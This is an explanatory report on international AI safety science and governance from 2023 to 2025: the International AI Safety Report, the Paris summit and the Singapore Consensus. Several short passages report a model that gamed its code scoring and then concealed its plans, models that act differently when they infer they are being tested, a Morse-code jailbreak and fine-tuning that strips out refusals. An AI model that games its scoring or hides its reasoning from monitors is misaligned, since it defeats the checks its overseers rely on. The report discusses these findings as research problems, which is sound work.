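# Scientific channels for international AI safety coordination after the Paris summit

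## The mandate, the first report and the Paris summit, 2023 to February 2025

The International AI Safety Report is a periodic scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which techniques can reduce them. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Governments asked for the review at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it since. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The Singapore Consensus, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, lists research priorities in technical AI safety that scientists agreed on at meetings in Singapore.

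Both documents are meant to give countries that compete over AI a common account of its dangers. Neither binds a government, and no government signs the text of either. Twelve days after the first full report appeared, the political setting changed at the Paris summit of February 2025, where heads of state and ministers talked mostly about investment and opportunity. How much the documents could still do depended partly on how governments had set up the process in 2023.

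### What governments asked for at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, called the Bletchley summit to discuss "frontier" AI, the most capable models at the time. On the first day, every country present, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks. Sunak said in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that until that week the world had lacked even a shared understanding of those risks. The declaration would become outdated as models improved, so he proposed an expert panel to keep that understanding current. The proposal was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Every country committed to nominate experts.

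The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) set out the terms. The countries agreed to "support the development" of an independent international report, to appear before the next summit. It would cover only the capabilities and risks of frontier models, summarise existing research instead of producing new material, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The hosts gave no reason for excluding recommendations. An obvious one is that Washington, Beijing and Brussels could all back a review of evidence but would have agreed on little regulatory advice.

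The report's founders saw it as a first step. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, that the summit series aimed to build knowledge and consensus about frontier risks, give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and work towards cooperation on risks that cross borders. The report served the first aim, and the other two were more likely to succeed if governments agreed on what the risks were.

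### How the report comes about

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules three months after Bletchley. They give most of the power to the chair, who appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers and has the final decision on scope and content, including the wording.

Countries and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must show where experts agree and explain where and why they disagree. They may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait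 for peer review.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the drafting and review process more fully in the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections in their field. The writers then combine the sections into one draft and send it to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer can require a change. For the January 2025 edition, the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

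The secretariat is based mainly in the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with some staff at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. Its civil servants advise on the choice of writers, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content, and Bengio has written that the British government agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". The chair's final say protects that independence, but the secretariat is not separate from the government that employs most of its staff.

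The rule against recommendations applies only to the report's text, so the chair can still give his own views on policy. When Bengio presented the report in early February 2025, he called for heavier international regulation and said he did not know how "we're going to get through this" without government intervention (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025).

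British officials have compared the AI report to the IPCC's climate assessments from the start, but the comparison is misleading in one respect, because the AI report has no government approval stage. Scientists write the IPCC's assessments, and government delegations then go through each summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. This is slow and lets a reluctant state weaken sentences, but it also means that a government cannot easily disown the findings afterwards, because its own delegates accepted them. Bengio's team published an interim version of the AI report in May 2024, six months after the mandate, and the full version about eight months later.

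The writers finalized the text on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note explaining that the risk assessments predated these results. He could hardly have done that in a few weeks if governments had to approve the report line by line. The drawback of not requiring such approval is that no government has accepted any sentence of the report.

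Some proposals compromise between the two models. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the reports of a planned UN panel on AI. The council would seek consensus but, failing that, could approve a report by a two-thirds majority. It could also amend the wording by the same majority. States would then have a stake in the text, but none could block it alone.

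### What government backing commits a state to

Officials and journalists have described the report as the work of 30 countries, or as "mandated" by more than 30. These descriptions cover several different acts, some much more significant than others.

| Form of backing | Who gave it to the January 2025 report | What it commits a state to |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to the mandate | 29 countries and the European Union, at Bletchley | Support for the making of a report, whatever its findings |
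| Commissioning | United Kingdom | Choosing the chair and launching the work |
| Funding and staffing | United Kingdom, with some staff from Mila | Running costs and officials' time, until the secretariat finds another home |
| Nominating an expert | 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations | One person's comments on drafts, and that person's help in spreading the findings at home |
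| Being listed | The same 33 | Nothing beyond the nomination |
| Signing the final text | Nobody, since the process has no such step | It would tie the state politically to the wording |

Nomination is the form that people most easily overrate. The nominees in January 2025 included officials with AI in their portfolio, such as Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for artificial intelligence, and academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group. A ministry official's comment may carry a government's view, but a professor's need not. In either case, the disclaimer at the front states that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote more bluntly in 2026 that the panel gave "technical feedback only".

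A signature carries more weight, although it need not create a legal duty either. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records how the EU prepared to endorse the Paris summit's statement. Member states approved it unanimously as a non-binding instrument, in a written vote that ended on the evening of 6 February. Officials in every capital had to clear the text before their government put its name to it, which they did not have to do for the scientific report.

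The totals vary because some count only countries and others include intergovernmental organisations. Bletchley brought together 29 countries and the European Union, which the hosts counted as 30. New Zealand later joined the panel, bringing the number of countries to 30. Nominees from the EU, the UN and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries) brought the panel to 33 seats. "30 countries" and "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations" therefore describe the same panel, but "33 governments" would be incorrect.

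The launch created a larger confusion about who had chosen the experts. The UK government's press release of 29 January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, referred to 100 experts "put forward by" 30 countries, but governments had put forward only the panel. Bengio had chosen the writers and senior advisers, who made up about two thirds of the 96 contributors.

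### The report of January 2025

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, is the baseline for reading everything later in this process. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes.

Malicious use covers deliberate harm done with AI: fraud, sexual imagery made without consent, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical attacks. Malfunctions are unintended harms, including unreliable answers, bias and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks come from wide deployment rather than from any single model. They include job losses, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, dependence on a handful of suppliers, environmental costs, and damage to privacy and copyright. The report treats open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can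 download, run and modify, as affecting many of these risks. Publishing the weights helps outside researchers find flaws, but a developer cannot recall a model once others have copies.

The report found that capabilities were advancing rapidly but did not predict how long this would last. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use roughly 100 times the training computation of the largest model of 2023. Experts disagreed about whether more computation would overcome the models' remaining weaknesses, and future progress could, according to the report, be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

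Scams, abusive imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations were already well-established harms, and no combination of techniques fully prevented them. Evidence of graver risks was only starting to appear. In experiments on planning the production of biological weapons, one AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access, and a leading company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. Making such a weapon still took substantial resources and expertise, and the risk was hard to assess fully because much of the relevant research was secret. In cybersecurity, researchers had built systems that found and exploited some weaknesses on their own and, with human help, discovered a previously unknown one in widely used software. The International AI Safety Report reached no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

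The contributors disagreed most about loss of control. They reported broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, wording that changed in later editions. They recorded only a range of views about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability and wanted attention to it because of its severity. The summary describes disagreement this way throughout, with "some" and "others" and no numbers or names. Policymakers can learn from this that serious people hold each view, but not how many do, or whether the split follows discipline, employer or country. This limits the "shared understanding" that Sunak wanted, since 96 people could endorse the same text and still disagree about the risk.

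They did agree on a description of the problem policymakers face, which they called the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance in sudden jumps, and solid evidence about a new risk takes time to gather. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures. If it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. In 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues added that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

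The International AI Safety Report named two ways of easing the dilemma. A company or regulator can decide in advance what evidence will trigger which safeguard, so that the response is already settled when the evidence arrives. Or it can require a developer to show that a model is safe before release, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Where a government should set the trigger and how much proof it should require are policy choices, which the mandate barred the report from making.

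The United States was listed as a nominating government, and its panel member was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The report was finished during Joe Biden's presidency and published nine days into Donald Trump's second term, so the listing is little evidence of the new administration's opinion of the work.

### Paris

The British minister Peter Kyle and the French minister Clara Chappaz wrote a joint foreword to the January report. They called it a foundation for the discussions in Paris and ended by saying that nobody would adopt AI without safety. France hosted the AI Action Summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It had widened the agenda to include innovation, culture, energy and access for poorer countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries,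 whereas Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit's closing text with its signatories. The organisers' version has six numbered paragraphs, including one of three sentences on "Trust and Safety". In that paragraph, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies and governments had launched there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the text. Elsewhere, the signatories listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among their priorities, alongside digital access, jobs and sustainability, but they wrote nothing about biological or cyber misuse, or about loss of control.

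They did not mention the International AI Safety Report either. The only scientific body they named was the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which did not yet exist. Nine months earlier, however, ministers of 27 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and an EU representative had adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and acknowledged the interim version of the report, as Jocelle Batapa Sigue recounted in *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

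A draft that EU officials circulated three days before the summit, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same safety paragraph and the same omission, so last-minute bargaining did not cause it. Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on no reference to existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. If so, it got only the first, because the final text has plenty on energy and the UN. The drafts don't show whether American pressure or French preference kept extreme risks out, and both governments may have wanted them left out.

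The report was on the summit's programme but received little of the leaders' attention, and accounts of this differ more in tone than in fact. The Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* lists it under the official "Trust in AI" track. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was disappointed by the whole event, recalls the report being discussed in "a back room". CSIS found Bengio "omnipresent" at the side events and safety nearly absent from the leaders' speeches. Bengio complained on X that science showed major risks that leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

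Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, for largely different reasons.

The American government at first gave no reason for not signing the summit statement, Reuters reported. CSIS cites reports that the administration disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance told the leaders he had not come to talk about AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He also warned against regulation that could kill a young industry. Neither the reported objections nor the speech addressed the scientific findings, which Vance could ignore because the statement did not contain them.

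A spokesperson for the British government explained that it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. A minister repeated this almost word for word five months later, in *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told BBC News that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal as a way of staying close to American partners, though Downing Street denied that the decision was about the United States. The complaint about security fits the text, which does not address the subject. But a footnote in the EU's draft limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach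 of previous Summits", and Britain had signed the earlier texts.

Signing in Paris was thus separate from backing the report. Six of the 29 Bletchley countries are missing from the list of Paris signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines. All six had nominees on the January panel, and the United Kingdom had commissioned the report and was running its secretariat. The United States stayed on the panel after Paris. In July 2025 the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* still showed an American nominee, by then Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The list no longer included the United States when the second edition came out in February 2026.

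### Two questions after Paris

The Paris summit left the scientific process intact but removed its most visible political audience. One question from then on is whether a shared understanding of risk survived among experts and among governments, since it could survive in one group and fail in the other. Among experts, the question is whether those from rival countries kept signing a common account, and whether that account contained more than a list of their disagreements. Among governments, the signs are whether they kept nominating people and whether they described the risks to each other in compatible terms.

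The other question is whether policymakers used the documents. "Use" can mean several things, and they run from weak to strong:

1. Citing. An official or a group of ministers mentions the document, as in Seoul in 2024. This shows awareness and little else.
2. Borrowing. Policymakers adopt its terms or its way of dividing up the problem, for instance by framing a consultation around the evidence dilemma.
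3. Writing in. Drafters carry its content into a law, a code of practice, a standard or official guidance, where a reader can compare the two texts.
4. Changing a decision. A government does something that it would not have done without the document.

The last is what the governments at Bletchley hoped for and by far the hardest to establish. Officials also read the studies that the report summarises, and they hear from companies and their own testing institutes, so a rule that matches the report may not have been influenced by it. Good evidence would be a decision-maker citing the report as a reason, or a draft that changed after the report came out. It is also possible to miss influence that did occur. The panel's members have the task of promoting the findings in their own countries, and several of them work in the ministries that write AI policy. A briefing from one of them to a minister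 could matter more than a line in a communiqué, and it would leave no public trace.

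## The Singapore Consensus of 2025

About ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 people from 11 countries met for a day in Singapore to discuss which technical problems in AI safety most need research. Their meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, produced *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a document of about 40 pages. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to organise the event, told the news agency AFP that "the mood was exactly the opposite of Paris" (The Star, *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, 2025). He told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

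The two events are hard to compare because governments in Paris had fallen out over multilateralism and global governance, while the scientists in Singapore left policy out of their text. The Singapore meeting could only show whether researchers from American and Chinese institutions would still put their names to a common technical document.

### How the text was written

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's media and digital sectors, convened the meeting with support from the digital ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. IMDA had planned it as the second conference in a series that began in December 2023, not as an improvised response to Paris. It was held alongside a machine learning conference that had brought some 8,500 people to the city.

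Singapore had its own reasons to host the conference. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025), the country's digital minister, conceded that Singapore might not make the most advanced chips or models, but said it could choose to "contribute constructively and not just comment from the sidelines". She mentioned working with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and a digital policy dialogue with China the year before. Few governments could invite researchers from both countries without one side suspecting that the other controlled the event.

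An Expert Planning Committee of eight prepared a consultation draft. Tegmark, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell worked at American universities, Song and Russell both at Berkeley. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj from Mila in Quebec, and Luke Ong from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing research agendas, including those of the UK's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It went to every participant for comment, and several rounds of revision followed.

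The schedule on 26 April 2025 left enough time to react to a draft but not to write one. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) lists an opening speech by Bengio, 90 minutes each on building safe systems and assessing risk, an hour on control, and an hour of smaller discussions after lunch. The document came out twelve days later, on 8 May, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

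"Consensus" is a loose term here. The organisers wanted to collect points on which diverse researchers broadly agreed, but they describe no vote and no way to record dissent. Members of the International AI Safety Report's panel, by contrast, can have any remaining objections printed. Five writing coordinators, two of them IMDA officials, compiled the text. According to a note beside the list of contributors, they gave their views "in their individual capacities", so listing an OpenAI employee or a civil servant does not commit OpenAI or a government to anything.

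The text draws heavily on the International AI Safety Report, which it describes as "backed by 33 governments", a common miscount. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025) records that the report's secretariat also sent its international lead to the conference.

Teo told participants that they would discuss how to "translate AI safety research into real, effective policy", and hoped that their work would feed into policy discussions, including a ministers' meeting a month later. On 28 May she chaired a closed-door roundtable on the science of AI safety with ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025).

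### Who came from the United States and China

The contributor list includes fifteen people affiliated with Chinese institutions, eight of them with Tsinghua. The American group is larger and has a different makeup.

| Kind of institution | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon | Tsinghua |
| Commercial AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London), Meta, Microsoft, xAI | None |
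| Research institutes and non-profits | RAND, METR, Redwood Research and others | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Concordia AI |
| National ministries and regulators | None | None |

The absence of Chinese companies matters because much of the document concerns what competing developers could share with one another, and nobody from a Chinese commercial developer was there to say what they would share. The International AI Safety Report had done slightly better, since its reviewers included the Chinese developer Zhipu.

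Accounts differ on whether the American government took part. *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that every government AI safety institute participated, "including the US AISI and its Chinese counterpart". The contributor list names staff of the British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes and of the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the American institute or any other federal body. The closest matches are RAND, a research organisation that advises the government but is not part of it, and New York City's technology office. The list also names no Chinese body called a safety institute.

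The newsletter's claim deserves some weight because Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, was a contributor (listed under xAI). A federal official may have attended without being listed. But the published names show no federal involvement, even though the US government still had a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel at the time. Tegmark's summary for AFP, "The Americans and the Chinese agree", is therefore true of researchers and some company staff, but it isn't evidence about either government.

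### Three layers of defence

The Singapore Consensus organised the field around "defence in depth", the engineering principle of placing several different safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could do, because any one of them may fail. Additional safeguards help only to the extent that they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous failure in ten, and their misses are independent, one failure in a thousand gets past all three. If a single weakness makes them all miss the same failures, one in ten still gets through.

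For AI, the layers are development (building a system that behaves as intended), risk assessment (finding out what harm it could still do) and control (watching it after release and stepping in when needed). These layers can overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system.

Poor measurement is the biggest problem in risk assessment. A test may measure skill at taking tests instead of the intended capability, its results may not carry over to real use, and it may fail to capture an abstract trait such as deceptiveness. Researchers who tried to measure the "values" of AI systems got very different results when they changed simple features of the experiment. The Singapore Consensus calls for a proper science of measurement, partly because precise measurements would let developers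 work with smaller safety margins.

A related problem is finding capabilities that ordinary tests miss. Users discovered only after one system's release that it would consistently explain how to build bombs if they asked in Morse code. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability, and it calls for efficient ways to infer that a rare or suppressed one exists.

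The Singapore Consensus also calls for testing arrangements in which an outside evaluator can test a model without being able to copy its parameters, and the developer does not learn which tests the evaluator ran, so it cannot prepare the model for them. Such arrangements are known to be possible, but researchers still need to work out how much access each kind of test requires, and much of the engineering remains to be done.

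**Development** starts with specification, which means stating what the system should do. This is hard because a system can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. In one case, a model whose code was scored automatically looked for flaws in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to conceal them.

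That result is awkward for defence in depth because a fix in one layer, training, damaged another. Anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning afterwards would have seen less of what it was doing. The Singapore Consensus also reports that some systems behave differently when they infer that they are in a simulation, which would weaken every assessment that relies on simulation. It lists both as research problems but does not discuss how far the layers of defence share weaknesses.

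Open-weight models pose another development problem. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can often undo this with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data. Nobody has a reliable remedy. Proposals include changing the data used in the earliest stage of training and teaching a model harmless falsehoods about dangerous subjects.

**Control** covers research on detecting when a deployed system misbehaves and on stopping or overriding it. Some of this work concerns today's products, and some concerns future systems that might resist supervision or outperform their supervisors. The Singapore Consensus also applies the term to society at large, adding research on tracking AI systems and the content they generate, recording incidents, and preparing institutions for disruption.

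### What rivals could share

Scientists who agree on all these problems may still withhold solutions from one another. The Singapore Consensus addresses this with the "area of mutual interest", meaning research results and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest.

The argument is that companies and states competing over AI normally guard useful results, but some safety results give a competitor very little advantage. An accident with one party's system, or an attack using it, can also harm everyone else, including through lost public trust. A developer that keeps such a safety result secret therefore gains almost nothing and remains exposed to a rival's mistakes, so it should share the result even with a rival it distrusts. Because the argument does not depend on goodwill, it suits the United States and China.

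The Singapore Consensus compares cooperation between competitors on AI safety to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same orders but work together on aviation safety information and standards. If a fault brings down an Airbus, Boeing wants to know whether its own aircraft could have the same fault, and both companies lose business when people are afraid to fly.

The comparison with aviation makes cooperation on AI safety look easier than it is, for two reasons. An airliner crash is public, and states investigate it under international rules whether or not the manufacturers agree, but an AI company can find a serious flaw in an internal test and tell nobody. Safety data on passenger jets also reveal little of military value, whereas a model's skill at cyberattacks is itself a military asset.

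*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), from which the contributors took much of the idea, describes a closer precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. AI safety research often cannot be explained without giving away sensitive information.

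Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of cooperating with rivals on AI safety. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. After assessing four kinds of work against these risks, they conclude that it is easier to cooperate on ways of verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols and standards than on shared infrastructure and evaluation methods.

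The Singapore text is more optimistic than this. Its introduction cites the paper in support of cooperation on "certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, and risk evaluations", although the paper places evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. A later passage partly corrects this impression. The contributors suggest that a developer should warn others if a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but add that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

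### An example: a shared risk threshold

The first area of mutual interest that the Singapore Consensus identifies is a carefully defined risk threshold, a level of measured risk at which a developer must act. For example, an American developer and a Chinese one could agree that if a model can substantially help a malicious user carry out a cyberattack, its developer must add safeguards before release.

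This makes the American company less exposed to criminals using an unprotected Chinese model, and vice versa. Each company can also worry somewhat less about losing the market to the other if it delays a release, provided it believes the other would delay too. Regulators in both countries get test results they can compare.

Companies appear to give up little, because each reveals what it considers dangerous but not much about how its models work. Bucknall and colleagues similarly conclude that, for protocols in general, writing down what all parties already know transfers almost no capability and need not expose secrets.

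The difficulty comes from the word "substantially", because both companies need the same test to apply that threshold. A good test of cyber skills includes methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Those methods can also improve products, so a company that shares its best testing methods may also be sharing its best engineering. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks. The instruction is therefore valuable for testing, and some developers now build it directly into their reasoning models.

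The test's content can be sensitive as well. Estimating how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to a country's power grid may require detailed knowledge of the grid, which no government would give a rival. A company that announces that its model has crossed the threshold also tells competitors and intelligence services what the model can do. Anyone trying to build such a capability could use the test to measure their progress.

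Enforcement is another problem, because a company could sign up to the threshold and quietly ignore it. Detecting this would require verification, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security.

So the definition of a threshold is easy to share, but the means of applying it are not. Davies quotes Tegmark saying that companies want to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce", but for thresholds this holds only until someone has to measure a model against them. Rivals could partly avoid the problem by using the same testing software while keeping their most sensitive tests private, or by limiting joint tests to subjects such as bias and false statements, where little is secret. Blind testing would help with the rest, if researchers can make it work.

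The argument has a similar weakness when a safety method also makes the product better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both less harmful and more useful. A developer that shares an improved version of the method helps its rivals improve their products. In other cases, research that protects one company puts another at a disadvantage. The Singapore text includes research on preventing outsiders from training a low-cost imitation on a model's outputs, which would benefit companies with leading closed models and hurt those trying to catch up. The contributors do not present this research as an area of mutual interest.

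### Why the contributors could agree

Bengio told AFP that there was "global convergence around the technical challenges in AI safety". The contributors converged in large part because they left some topics out.

The Singapore Consensus excludes research on AI policy, so nobody had to take a position on regulation, export controls or who should enforce a threshold. It acknowledges that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. The exclusion is not strict, since the text covers hardware mechanisms that could one day verify compliance with international agreements, but it never proposes such an agreement.

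The contributors also declined to settle definitions. Researchers use "alignment", for example, in several incompatible ways, some of which assume that AI systems have goals or values. The contributors used it to mean roughly that AI behaves as intended, and stated that their glossary only recorded how they used each term, without claiming that their definitions were better than the alternatives. This let them accept the whole document without giving up the definitions they preferred.

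Most importantly, the Singapore Consensus covers what to study and mostly avoids saying how large the risks are. On loss of control, it repeats the International AI Safety Report's statement that experts disagree, and treats the disagreement as a reason for more research. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary and one who expects a catastrophe can both support a study that might prove them right. The agreement is real, but it was easy to reach because nobody had to change their mind about the danger.

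The Singapore Consensus is not completely neutral. Just after the passage on disagreement, it quotes a well-known statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it devotes a subsection to controlling artificial superintelligence. Someone who considers these scenarios a distraction would have written a different list of research priorities.

### Whether the list sets priorities

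The Singapore Consensus has the word "priorities" in its full title, but it has no ranking, budget or timetable. Its 13 sections cover subjects from filtering training data to how institutions should adapt if AI systems come to act as autonomous entities, so a research funder with money for three projects could use it to justify almost any three.

This falls short of the organisers' own aim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI's web page presenting the document, describes "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal of the meeting. In the document itself, the aim is to "identify and synthesise" them. Much of the document's breadth comes from the committee's method, which was to merge existing agendas and try to include the topics that participants suggested. Adding a topic pleased whoever proposed it and took nothing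 from the others, while cutting one or placing it last would have started an argument. The Center for AI Safety, which was sympathetic to the project, noted that the result contained no technical advances.

In the same month, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked 105 research areas using ratings from 53 specialists, who considered each area's importance and how much progress further work could bring. According to its abstract, tests for specific dangerous capabilities (biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception) and better oversight of AI agents were near the top. A survey can produce a ranking because the researchers average the scores and nobody has to endorse the result, whereas a joint text needs everyone to agree, or at least not to object.

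IMDA officials defended the document in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, as "not merely a list of ideas" but a research roadmap and a common language for countries that want to work together, including those of Southeast Asia. "Roadmap" is an overstatement, because the document sets no order of work and no end goal. The case for it as a common language is stronger. If an American laboratory proposes a joint project on incident reporting to a Chinese university, both can point to a document in which colleagues from each country describe the subject as legitimate and mutually useful. A wide list helps here, because it is hard to predict which subjects governments will tolerate cooperation on, and those subjects may not be the most important ones.

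Defence in depth offers a second justification. If safety depends on several layers, neglecting any of them is dangerous, and a short list of topics would encourage funders to neglect some. This argument supports covering all three layers, but not giving every topic within them equal standing. The contributors came closest to choosing among topics when they marked areas of mutual interest, which they did explicitly in only four places: risk thresholds, some work on dangerous capabilities, incident records, and the evaluation of companies' risk-management frameworks. The revised edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), adds a chapter on research priorities by policy area.

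## The two updates of October and November 2025

The scientists in Singapore took much of their understanding of AI's risks from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which was becoming outdated by the autumn. Yoshua Bengio's team published two short interim editions, called Key Updates, before the next full report. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and risks, and the second, on 25 November, covered safeguards.

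### Why once a year was too slow

According to *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the reason for the change is that a yearly publication cannot keep up with AI, where significant developments can take only months, sometimes weeks. This had already been a problem for the January edition, when Bengio had to add a note about OpenAI's o3 model to a text his writers had finished only weeks before.

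Bengio and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, made the case at more length in an opinion piece published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They pointed to rising test scores. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, it had risen from about 75% to 85%.

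They also argued that people get used to new capabilities quickly. In January 2025 "reasoning models" were a novelty with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people used them every day without thinking about it. People who adjust to each advance as it arrives can easily lose track of the pace. A dated series of reports helps because a minister's adviser can compare two editions.

Still, almost nine months passed between the January report and the first update, which is slow for a field that can change in weeks.

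### What models could do by late 2025

Most of the new capabilities came from reasoning models. Developers first train a model to predict text, using an enormous body of data. This stage is called pre-training, and for years developers got most of their gains by making it bigger. The newer gains came from using reinforcement learning after pre-training. Developers gave the model problems with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics or programming, and rewarded it for getting them right. The model learned to work through intermediate steps before answering, because that earned the reward more often. Developers had used reinforcement learning on earlier models too, but mainly to make them follow instructions and converse naturally.

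The other change was to use more computing power when a model answers a question. The model can then write a longer chain of steps and compare several routes to a solution, so the same model does better on hard questions, at a higher cost.

Bengio and colleagues noted that these gains had needed few larger training runs and that this mattered for governance, but did not say how. For example, a rule that identifies powerful models by their training computation, as the EU's AI Act does, can miss improvements that come from computation at the time of use. Large training runs continued, though, and the four models trained with the most computation up to then all came out in 2025.

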